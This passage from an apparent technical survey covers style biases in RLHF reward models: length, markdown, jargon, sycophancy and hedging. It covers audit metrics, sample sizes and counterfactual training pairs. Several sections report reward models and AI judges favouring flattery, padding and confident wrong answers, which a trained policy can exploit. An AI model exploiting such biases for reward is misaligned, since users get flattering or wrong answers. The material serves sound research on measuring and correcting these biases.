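Miscal_p = (1/N) Σ |1(Δs_i > 0) − H_i|

The human skew rate is the average of H_i. The reward model's skew should be close to this figure, which may be far from 50%. If people prefer the plainer version in four pairs out of five, a reward model that splits its choices evenly overvalues the attribute.

The two rates can disagree. Suppose the reward model and the human majority each prefer the longer version in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs. Their skew rates are identical, yet miscalibration is 100%. In general, let b be the share of pairs in which only the reward model prefers the version with more of the attribute, and c the share in which only the human majority does. Then

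model skew − human skew = b − c, and miscalibration = b + c.

The difference in skew shows which way the reward model leans compared with people, and miscalibration shows how often their choices differ. Augmentation that penalizes an attribute targets b. If b and c are both large and nearly equal, lowering the attribute's score everywhere will correct some choices and spoil about as many others.

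Neither rate measures how large the score differences are. An attribute that adds 0.01 points to every response has a skew of 100%, even though a policy would gain almost no reward from it. The average difference in reward, which RATE estimates, does measure their size.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) measure size differently in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. They take two different responses to a prompt, change one of 15 attributes in one of them, and check whether the reward model's preference flips. The attributes include verbosity and assertiveness, as well as substantive ones such as correctness. In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the better answer vague lowered its reward but didn't reverse the preference, whereas making it encourage cheating did. A flip shows that the change outweighed every other difference between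 the responses, which is close to what happens when a developer selects the best of N samples. But the flip rate also depends on how far apart the original scores were, so developers can compare it between attributes only if they use the same pairs of responses for all of them.

### The audit of five attributes

Bharadwaj and colleagues audited four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same 80,000 Skywork preference pairs. They also audited three general-purpose language models used as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o wrote all the responses.

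Three people voted on each pair, and the majority decided. For every attribute except vagueness, the voters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid study participants. They could choose either response or a tie, and they had to give a written reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues then removed pairs with ties or no majority, so the results for each attribute cover fewer than 100 pairs. The table gives averages over the four reward models.

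| Attribute | Pairs kept | Reward model skew | Human skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | 89.5% | About the same | About 15% |
| Length | 89 | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 91 | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | 85 | Slightly below human | About 50% | 40.6% |
| Vagueness | 98 | About 61% | Well below the models' | Above 50% |

The figure for length follows from the others, since average miscalibration over the five attributes was 39.4%.

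Jargon is a much better candidate for augmentation than lists, although ranking the attributes by the reward models' skew would put structure first and jargon near the bottom. The reward models scored the list version higher about nine times in ten, and the human majority chose it about as often. The models scored the version with jargon higher slightly less than half the time, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models against lists, agreement with people got slightly worse.

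Miscalibration is easier to interpret when compared with the rate expected by chance. If the reward models' choices about jargon were unrelated to the human choices, skews of 47.5% and 20.9% would still produce disagreement in 48.5% of pairs. The observed rate was above 50%, so on these pairs there was no sign that the models' choices tracked when people would accept technical language. For structure, unrelated choices with skews of 89.5% would disagree in only 18.8% of pairs. The observed rate was only slightly lower, at 15%. Most of the agreement about structure comes from a shared general preference for lists, so the result is weak evidence that the models can distinguish the questions for which prose is better.

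The three AI judges differed from the reward models most clearly on sycophancy. They preferred the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used one of these judges in place of human voters would conclude that people like flattery, and would see no problem with a reward model that rewarded it. Automated searches for biases often rely on AI judges, so people should confirm what those searches find about tone.

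These reward models are no longer recent, but in 2026 Fein and colleagues found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five high-quality models, including the state of the art. The table shows what an audit can find, but developers still have to audit the reward model they use.

### Comparing the audit with the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in their sample of Skywork training pairs. When only one response contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for lists.

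The human voters in the audit rejected technical language about four times in five, although the jargon figure alone would suggest that people slightly prefer it. Technical terms may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. The researchers suggest that jargon also stood out more when little else differed between the responses. The two groups of people and their prompts also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

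They then calculated how strongly the difference in an attribute between two responses correlated with which one was chosen. On the audit pairs, the average correlation over the five attributes was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for a reward model's. For length, the figures were −0.09 and +0.67. A weak pattern in the training data had apparently become strong in the trained models. The correlation for length is higher than a skew of 60.1% might suggest, but skew counts only how often the longer version wins, while the correlation also depends on how much longer it is.

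Training-data statistics are still useful because they can explain a bias that the audit has found. If annotators favoured an attribute in the training pairs, their preference is a plausible cause of the bias, and the developer can address it by adding pairs in which that attribute loses. If they didn't, the reward model may have learned the bias elsewhere, and the developer has less reason to expect such pairs to remove it.

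### How many pairs an audit needs

For length, the difference in skew is 60.1 − 33.7 = 26.4 percentage points. The human figure corresponds to 30 of the 89 remaining pairs. The simplest confidence interval treats the model's choices and the human choices as separate samples:

standard error = √(0.601 × 0.399 / 89 + 0.337 × 0.663 / 89) = 0.072.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 14.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 41 points. With all 100 original pairs, it would have run from about 13 to 40.

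This calculation ignores the fact that the reward models and the people judged the same pairs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the formula for paired samples, which uses the difference within each pair. For two yes-or-no choices, it becomes

standard error = √((miscalibration − gap²) / N).

With miscalibration at 44%, the highest value consistent with the published averages, the standard error for length is 0.065 and the interval is about 14 to 39 points. The 60.1% figure is an average over four reward models, so the true interval is probably a little narrower. Either way, the interval excludes zero but is too wide to show whether the overvaluation is moderate or severe.

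The gap for structure is about zero. With 95 pairs and miscalibration of 15%, the interval extends about 8 points in each direction. The reward models could therefore slightly overvalue or undervalue lists, but a gap as large as the one for length is very unlikely.

Smaller gaps need many more pairs. At 40% miscalibration, the paired formula gives the following approximate numbers of pairs for an 80% chance that the interval excludes zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per vote, so the last column is calculated at $3 per pair, excluding platform fees.

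| True gap in skew | Pairs needed | Payments to voters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 71 | $213 |
| 10 points | 306 | $918 |
| 5 points | 1,247 | $3,741 |

A hundred pairs can therefore identify the attributes that a reward model overvalues most, but a non-significant result from so few pairs doesn't show that an attribute is free of bias. A developer with 20 candidates could start with about 100 pairs for each, which would cost about $6,000 in payments, then collect more votes for those with uncertain results. Testing 20 candidates also risks false positives, since about one 95% interval would be expected to exclude zero by chance even if the reward model had no bias on any of them. Zilinskas and colleagues also tested many features and corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

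The usual formulas can give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with known answers and found that the standard 95% interval for a single rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For the human skew on length, the Wilson interval is 25% to 44%, almost the same as the standard 24% to 44%. The difference matters more when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If every voter in a small sample chose the list, the standard interval would have zero width, wrongly suggesting certainty.

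### How far to trust the human votes

The reported agreement rates show how often the three voters were unanimous. They agreed on 56 of 98 pairs for vagueness, 40 of 95 for structure, and only 14 of 89 for length, where the other 75 pairs had a majority of two. Three people choosing between two answers at random would agree a quarter of the time. Voters could also choose a tie, so this comparison is inexact, but the majority vote on a single length pair is clearly unreliable.

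The overall preference for shorter versions is more reliable, since the human majority chose the longer version in 30 of 89 pairs, well below half. But the individual votes are so noisy that zero miscalibration is an unrealistic target. A reward model that always chose the shorter version would still disagree with the majority in 33.7% of the length pairs. For attributes that divide people, the difference in skew is a better guide than miscalibration. More votes on each pair would help show whether the disagreement comes from noise or from real differences in taste.

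In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) studied how many ratings researchers need to tell two models apart. They used datasets in which many people had judged whether text was unsafe, toxic or offensive. In one test, they altered 30% of a simulated model's answers and tried to detect the difference. On a dataset of 350 conversations with 123 raters, a comparison by majority label took 5,000 ratings, with 40 people per conversation. On a second dataset, several measures needed 500 ratings when the analysis ignored who had given them, but 2,500 when it accounted for the batches in which people worked, because a rater's tastes affect every item that person judges. One rater per item was sometimes enough on the second dataset, so the usual three to five raters per item isn't always too few.

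By this standard, Bharadwaj and colleagues handled most of their attributes well. They recruited 300 people for each and allowed nobody more than three votes, so no individual had much influence. For vagueness, however, the questions required expert knowledge, so the three voters were the researchers themselves, and they judged every pair. Their high agreement may partly reflect a shared idea of what counts as vague, and other experts might judge it differently.

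Different voters and pairs can produce very different results for seemingly the same attribute. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared markdown answers with plain prose that had the same content. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the interval around the human figure runs from about 39% to 73%, still well below the 89.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for structured answers. A developer would correct a preference for formatting based on Soumik's result but leave it alone based on theirs. The rewrites, prompts and voters all differed, so it is impossible to tell which caused the gap. Before acting on either result, a developer should repeat the vote with the intended users and the kind of formatting that the policy produces.

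People can rely on the same shortcuts as reward models. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French voting data, warns that some users may judge answers by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both carefully. Requiring a written reason, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, probably reduces this but cannot rule it out. If voters choose lists because lists look thorough, a reward model that favors lists to the same degree is well calibrated to their votes but still rewards appearance.

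It is hard to tell from votes alone whether such a preference is a mistake. Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations than after a single question, perhaps because people rely on it less once they have read more. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who stop. When the researchers adjusted the ranking of models for style, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places, but they did not show that the new ranking matched independent tests of ability any better. The adjustment may have removed some useful information along with the bias.

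Pairs with a known better answer avoid part of this problem. Soumik tested how five AI judges respond to length using two kinds of pairs. When answers were expanded to nearly three times their length, three judges preferred the longer version, one preferred the shorter, and one was almost neutral. When complete answers were cut short, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Together, the two results separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, which a vote on expanded answers alone cannot do. A developer can build similar pairs for other attributes, for instance by formatting a wrong answer as a list and leaving the right one in prose. If the reward model chooses the wrong answer because of the list, it is making a mistake even if voters like lists.

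## Length and markdown formatting

Developers who vary the style of training pairs nearly always start with length and markdown, the notation that turns asterisks into bold type and hyphens into bullet points. Both are easy to measure, since a program can count words, list markers and asterisks across a whole dataset. Both are also easy to change, and deleting markdown symbols leaves the words untouched. Both also correlate with reward. In all four preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, preferred responses were longer on average than rejected ones. The gap was 20% in votes by Chatbot Arena users and 36% in AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 picks the winner.

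Neither length nor markdown formatting is purely stylistic, since an extra sentence may contain a fact the reader needs and numbered steps can help. In the audit by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected added length but chose lists about as often as the reward models did, so the two attributes call for different treatment. For length, the goal is a reward model that rewards information but not word count, which requires rewrites that change one without the other.

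### Separating length from content

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build two kinds of counterfactual pairs. They divide responses into five bins by token count and treat responses in the same bin as equally long.

- Content-fixed pairs express the same meaning at different lengths. The rewriter adds or deletes filler, redundant words and repeated sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format.
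- Length-fixed pairs stay in the same bin but differ in what they tell the reader. The rewriter might remove a detail or substitute different information.

GPT-4o-mini produced about 945,000 rewritten pairs from 50,000 preference pairs in which the longer response had won. Scores from a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B, replaced the existing labels and were used to identify the original pairs in which length had decided the preference.

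Suppose answer A states three times that exercise is good for the heart, while the shorter answer B covers both the heart and diabetes. The reward model scores A higher. The rewriter then cuts A to B's length without changing its meaning, producing A′. If the model now scores B above A′, its preference has flipped, and A probably won because of the repetition. Kim and colleagues call a pair length-biased when more than half of such comparisons flip, which happened in 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%).

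For each of these pairs, they add the flipped comparisons to the training data, with B preferred to A′. This removes the advantage of extra words. They also add comparisons between A and A″, a version of similar length with worse content, and label A as the winner. These train the reward model to judge content when length doesn't distinguish the responses. The final training set has 412,286 pairs.

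A rewrite can change more than length, which weakens this method. If the rewriter drops a useful fact while shortening A, the model may be right to switch to B, in which case the switch isn't evidence about the effect of length. A trained classifier checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning, but it rejected only about 1,000 of 474,000 content-fixed pairs, so either GPT-4o-mini made very few mistakes or the classifier missed the small ones. Some content-fixed rewrites also change the format, so these pairs don't fully separate length from markdown.

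Kim and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 3-billion-parameter reward model on the new pairs, then used the old and new versions to train a policy.

| Measure | Original reward model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench, chat questions | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
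| Policy's win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| The same win rate, adjusted for length | 19.0% | 37.2% |

The reward model no longer favors longer responses, but it doesn't seem to have learned much about content either. Its average RewardBench score was roughly 50% both before and after fine-tuning, which is what guessing would score. Its score on chat questions fell by 23 points, perhaps because length had been its most useful cue there. As Kim and colleagues note, the new scores are more balanced across categories, but they are centered around chance.

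The policy results are more encouraging. Answers became 45% shorter and still won more often, even without the adjustment for length. The method now needs testing on a reward model that can judge content well, since OpenLLaMA-3B dates from 2023. That test should update all of the model's weights, because LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights, left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 24.8%.

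### Reward models that penalize length

All of this assumes that the reward model favours long answers. In the mathematics test by Fein and colleagues, only one of the five reward models did, an OpenAssistant model from 2023 built on DeBERTa. Three of the four newer models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI.

Fein and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct make 100 attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For each problem, they picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two or three times longer with the same final answer, and the rewrites averaged 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

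| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long, and its 83.7% score mostly reflects a bias toward long answers. The four newer models can distinguish them, but less accurately when the correct solution is wordy. The Allen Institute's model ranked a wrong answer above a verbose correct one 44% of the time. The likely cause is overcorrection when the newer models' training data was curated.

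The test doesn't show why these models score the longer versions lower. The rewriting prompt included instructions to add explanation and context, not just words, so the models may be penalizing explanation as well as padding. A small model also wrote the longer versions, and if it introduced errors, some of the lower scores are justified.

Ordinary responses would have misled a developer about this model's length bias. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's scores have a correlation of 0.27 with length, presumably in part because longer responses there are often better. A developer who saw only that figure might train the model against length, which it already penalizes, and make the penalty larger.

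Fein and colleagues also tried removing the internal direction that separates long solutions from short ones. Accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute's model and fell from 83.7% to 46.6% for DeBERTa. The same procedure corrected opposite biases because it removes the length signal rather than adding a fixed penalty. Preference pairs in which the longer answer always loses can't correct both. If a reward model already penalizes length, the developer needs pairs in which a verbose right answer beats a concise wrong one.

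### Which formatting reward models favour

Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the fullest comparison of separate formatting features. They collected responses containing a feature, deleted the feature, and checked which version each of seven models preferred, using 200 pairs per feature. The models include reward models of several designs and GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, with ties counted as half.

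| Model | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias-Llama-3-8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 |

The models favoured bold type most consistently, followed by lists. They differed so sharply on emoji that a single "formatting" attribute would have averaged strong preferences for and against. OffsetBias, which its developers fine-tuned from FsfairX to reduce several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists.

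These models are now old, but Skywork-V2-8B still favored bold text in the 2026 tests by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy.

Zhang and colleagues' reward model learned to prefer lists from a few hundred pairs, but fewer would have been enough. About 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) raised the preference from 51% to 71.5%, and ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. The preference for bold text took more pairs to develop, rising from 57.5% to 66% with about 250 and to 88% with about 500. A reward model may learn the opposite preference just as quickly, so a developer who adds pairs in which lists always lose should add them in small batches and measure the skew rate after each one.

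Formatting bias can also disappear without an obvious loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with separate outputs for quality and format, which reduced its preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Accuracy on the harder chat questions of RewardBench rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Before testing, they removed the pairs in which only one response used bold or a list. The test is still a fair measure of general ability, but it can't detect harm in cases where a list was the better choice.

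### Style against correctness

A test with known right answers avoids the question of whether people are right to like lists. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents each right and each wrong answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed markdown. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three Easy comparisons the right answer has the richer style, in the three Normal ones the styles match, and in the three Hard ones the wrong answer has the richer style.

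The difference between Easy and Hard accuracy shows how much style influences the reward model, and Normal accuracy shows how well it judges content. In 2024, the highest-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard.

RM-Bench's style variants also differ in content. Correct chat answers average 40 tokens in the concise version and 351 in the detailed one, so the concise version is a summary that omits most of the answer. Removing markdown from correct safety answers shortened them from 385 tokens to 172, far more than deleting the formatting symbols alone would. RM-Bench therefore tests length, information and formatting together. A reward model that picks the wrong answer has still made an error, but it is hard to tell which of the three caused it.

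Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated formatting better in *SteerRM*. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in markdown, then make a plain version of each by deleting only the markup. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the features that respond strongly and consistently to the markup. Most of these are in the first few layers. Sun and colleagues switched off the top ten whenever the reward model scored a response, without retraining it.

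Across six reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B, Hard accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points, while Easy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. Easy accuracy fell mostly because the models could no longer rely on formatting that happened to favor the right answer. The table compares some of these results with two length corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested on the older FsfairX model. One subtracts a fixed amount of reward per character, and the other estimates how much reward is associated with length and subtracts that.

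| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | SteerRM | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| Tulu-3-8B | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu-3-8B | SteerRM, its own features | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B | SteerRM, features found in Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| FsfairX | Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
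| FsfairX | Estimated length effect | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the wrong corrections. Subtracting the estimated length effect gives FsfairX the best Hard score in the table but lowers its Easy score by 20 points, so its bias toward rich answers has become a bias toward plain ones. Correcting Tulu with Skywork's features is a more serious problem because it lowers the Normal score by ten points, and formatting can't affect the choice there. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu uses some of those features to score clarity or structure. If so, even two reward models built on the same base model need separate corrections.

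The Allen Institute's model that penalised verbose mathematics is also among the six. Without correction, it scores 90.7% on Easy and 43.8% on Hard, which shows a strong preference for longer, more formatted answers. The effect of length on its scores evidently varies, perhaps because of the markdown, the extra information in the detailed answers, or the mixture of subjects.

In 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models on the Hard comparisons before editing the models. The best, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, scored 60.0% with every prompt counted equally. Weighting the four subjects equally, as the original benchmark does, would lower its score to 54.9%, still above the 46.6% of the larger 2024 Skywork model. It scored 83.9% on safety but only 31.5% on chat, where the five models averaged 26%. Reward models have therefore improved since 2024, but unevenly, and style still overrides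 correctness in most of the chat comparisons.

### When people chose the plainer answer

RM-Bench uses answers that GPT-4o and other models wrote for the test. To see how reward models handle real disagreements between style and preference, Liu, Miao and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. They kept English, single-turn prompts without code on which the voter had a clear preference. From these they took pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much markdown, and the voter chose the other answer. The final set has 1,000 pairs, with no rewriting. The unedited reward models agreed with the voters this often:

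| Reward model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 36.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% |

These scores differ from ordinary accuracy scores because the longer answer lost in every pair. A program would score 100% by always picking the shorter answer and zero by always picking the longer one.

An unbiased model can also score above or below 50% on pairs selected because people chose the shorter answer. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60 of 100 unselected pairs, which is in line with open preference datasets. A reward model also chooses the longer answer in 60 and agrees with people in 70 pairs overall. Both then choose the longer answer in 45 pairs and the shorter in 25. The model is therefore right in 25 of the 40 pairs where people chose the shorter answer (62.5%), and in 45 of the other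 60 (75%). It chooses the longer answer as often as people do, but testing it only on the first group makes it look worse than it is. A model that chose the longer answer equally often but could not judge content would score 40% on that group.

The selection also includes noisy labels. Each label is one person's vote, and another person would sometimes vote differently, so even a reward model that perfectly predicted the average reader's preference would get some pairs wrong.

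The lowest scores still suggest a bias towards length and formatting. With the same 60% assumption, suppose RM-Mistral-7B also chose the longer answer in 60 pairs out of 100. To score 20.3%, it would have to choose the longer answer in 80% of the pairs where people rejected it, but in only 47% of those where people preferred it. It is much more plausible that the model chooses longer, more formatted answers too often. InternLM2-7B's score alone isn't enough to tell whether it does the same. A matching set of pairs in which people chose the longer answer would help assess both models, and would also show whether a correction had made a model favour short answers indiscriminately. The Chatbot Arena pairs of Kim and colleagues also lack such a set, so their rise from 24.9% to 49.3% shows a weaker preference for length but doesn't show better judgement.

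Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B has the best Hard score on RM-Bench but the second worst score here. The larger and smaller models in its family gave long mathematical solutions lower scores, while this model usually scores the longer answer higher in open-ended chat. A developer who treats length as a single attribute with a single direction would reduce one of these biases and worsen the other.

### What to vary, and where

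The evidence supports splitting length into padding and added detail, and formatting into lists, headers, bold and emoji. The table is a suggested starting point for a reward model that has the usual biases on chat, but the developer's own audit should override it.

| Attribute | Rewrite | Which version should win | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Add filler and repetition, keep every fact | The better answer, against a padded worse one. Where the model penalizes length, a padded right answer against a concise wrong one | Open-ended chat for the first kind, mathematics and factual questions for the second |
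| Added detail | Replace useful details with filler, keep the length | The version with the details | Questions that need an explanation |
| Lists | Turn prose into bullets with the same wording, and the reverse | Whichever people choose for that kind of prompt | Advice and conversation, with how-to guides and procedures kept separate |
| Headers | Remove the headings only | Whichever people choose | Short answers, separately from long documents |
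| Bold | Delete the asterisks only | Neither, or the human proportion | All kinds |
| Emoji | Delete or insert emoji only | Depends on the direction of the bias | Casual chat, separately from professional requests |

The list includes added detail to teach the reward model to reward information, so that the padding pairs don't teach it to penalize every long answer. Bold is the safest of the six attributes to vary because the rewrite changes no words and the bias appears in almost every model tested. The evidence for varying headers is the weakest because most of these studies either left them out or mixed them with other markdown.

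When two versions have identical words, the developer can set the size of the correction through the labels. If readers choose the bold version 60% of the time, the developer should label it the winner in 60% of the added pairs. On those pairs, Bradley-Terry training moves the bonus for bold toward ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. Labeling the pairs as ties would move it toward zero.

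## Hedging, confidence and tone

A developer can let readers' taste decide how much bold type to reward, because removing it doesn't change what an answer claims. Hedging does change the claim, so taste can't settle whether to reward it. The same hedge can improve a wrong answer and worsen a right one. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. "The answer is Canberra" is better than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra", because the answer is right and the doubt is unhelpful. If both versions named Sydney, the hedged one would be better, since it warns the user to check.

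### Three attributes that lists often merge

A list entry called "confidence" or "assertiveness" can cover three different attributes. Hedging phrases, such as "I'm not entirely sure", express doubt about an answer in words. A stated confidence level quantifies that doubt, as in "Confidence: 9 out of 10". Tone is how an answer addresses the reader, including its warmth, formality and polish, and need not convey anything about certainty.

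Liu, Miao and colleagues list hedging and confidence separately, but they use "confidence" to mean assertive wording rather than a stated level of confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied assertiveness by telling language models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", which changes certainty and tone together.

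Reward models usually penalize phrases of doubt, but He et al. found that they can reward a precise-looking confidence range, so the two attributes need separate entries.

Vagueness is separate from hedging because a vague answer leaves out details without admitting doubt. Some qualifications are part of the claim itself, so deleting them can change what it means. For example, "This drug is safe for most adults" may become false if a rewriter deletes "most". The rewrites should therefore change only the expressed doubt about whether the answer is right.

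### Why a reward model shouldn't ignore hedging

Fein and colleagues propose a ranking for reward models that are capable of judging the task. Let C be a correct answer and I an incorrect one, both stated directly, and let +U mark the version with an expression of uncertainty. The scores should then satisfy

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I).

A reward model that ignored hedging would satisfy this formula, because each "≥" allows a tie. But Fein and colleagues also hold that the hedged wrong answer should actually be preferred to the direct one, and the policy's incentives show why a tie isn't enough. Suppose the policy's answer has probability p of being right. Let a be the extra reward for stating a right answer directly, and b the extra reward for hedging a wrong one. Hedging then loses pa on average and gains (1 − p)b, so it pays when

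p < b / (a + b).

Suppose hedging lowers the reward by a when the answer is right and raises it by b when the answer is wrong. If a and b are equal, the policy gets more reward by hedging whenever its answer is more likely wrong than right. If b is three times a, it gets more by hedging whenever the answer is less than 75% likely to be right. With a reward model that ignores hedging, a and b are both zero, so training doesn't encourage the policy to flag doubtful answers. A flat penalty for hedging is worse because it makes b negative, so the direct version gets more reward even when the answer is almost certainly wrong.

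Hedging has to lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, so a fixed bonus or penalty for hedging cannot produce the ranking with strict preferences. The effect of hedging on the score has to depend on the reward model's estimate of whether the answer is right.

### Pairs that need an answer key

Four kinds of counterfactual pair would teach the ranking.

| Winner | Loser | What the pair teaches |
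|---|---|---|
| Canberra, direct | Canberra, hedged | Needless doubt makes a right answer worse |
| Canberra, hedged | Sydney, hedged | Correctness still counts when both answers are hedged |
| Sydney, hedged | Sydney, direct | Admitting doubt makes a wrong answer less bad |
| Canberra, hedged | Sydney, direct | Correctness outweighs confident wording |

The last kind follows logically from the two above it, but it is worth including because current reward models often get it wrong.

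The usual method of rewriting only the rejected response can't produce this set, because the style the developer adds is rejected in every new pair. Adding hedges teaches the reward model a fixed preference against hedging, and making the responses more assertive teaches it a fixed preference against assertiveness, even when the answer is right.

To label the two Canberra versions and the two Sydney versions correctly, the developer needs to know which city is the capital, and ordinary preference labels don't record that. Questions with an answer key avoid the problem. Fein and colleagues used school mathematics, academic multiple-choice questions, general-knowledge questions with plausible wrong answers, and various reasoning tasks. For requests without a key, such as career advice, a developer could rely on what the reward model learns from the keyed questions and check a sample by hand.

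Developers can also use the labels to set how confident a model must be before a direct answer earns more reward on average than a hedged one. Suppose a developer wants the direct version to score 0.5 higher when the answer is right (a = 0.5) and the hedged version to score 1.5 higher when it is wrong (b = 1.5), which puts the threshold at 75% confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, in pairs that differ only in hedging, the direct version should then win about 62% of the time when the answer is right, and the hedged version about 82% of the time when it is wrong.

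This works only where the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, and there are equal numbers of each, the hedged version will win about 60% of the time and the model will learn a flat bonus of about 0.4 points for hedging. That may be acceptable on questions too hard for the reward model, but including many more wrong answers than right ones will make the bonus larger. The audit should therefore report the skew rate separately for right and wrong answers.

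The hedges also need to vary, because a reward model trained on one opening phrase may learn only about that phrase. It makes sense to train on several phrases and keep others for testing. Asking a language model to answer cautiously gives more variety but changes too much else. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

### How reward models score hedged answers

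Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their study of length. They compared answers that begin "The answer is ..." with versions that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The table gives simple averages over the four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the right answer (points) |
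|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Allen Institute Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |

Under the proposed ranking, both percentages should be close to 100%. Instead, all five models usually scored a direct wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the Allen Institute's model on the general-knowledge questions, where the hedged version scored higher 62.6% of the time. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was only about 50% to begin with.

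The penalty for hedging barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one 99.7% of the time on academic questions whose answers it otherwise ranked correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those whose answers it ranked wrongly.

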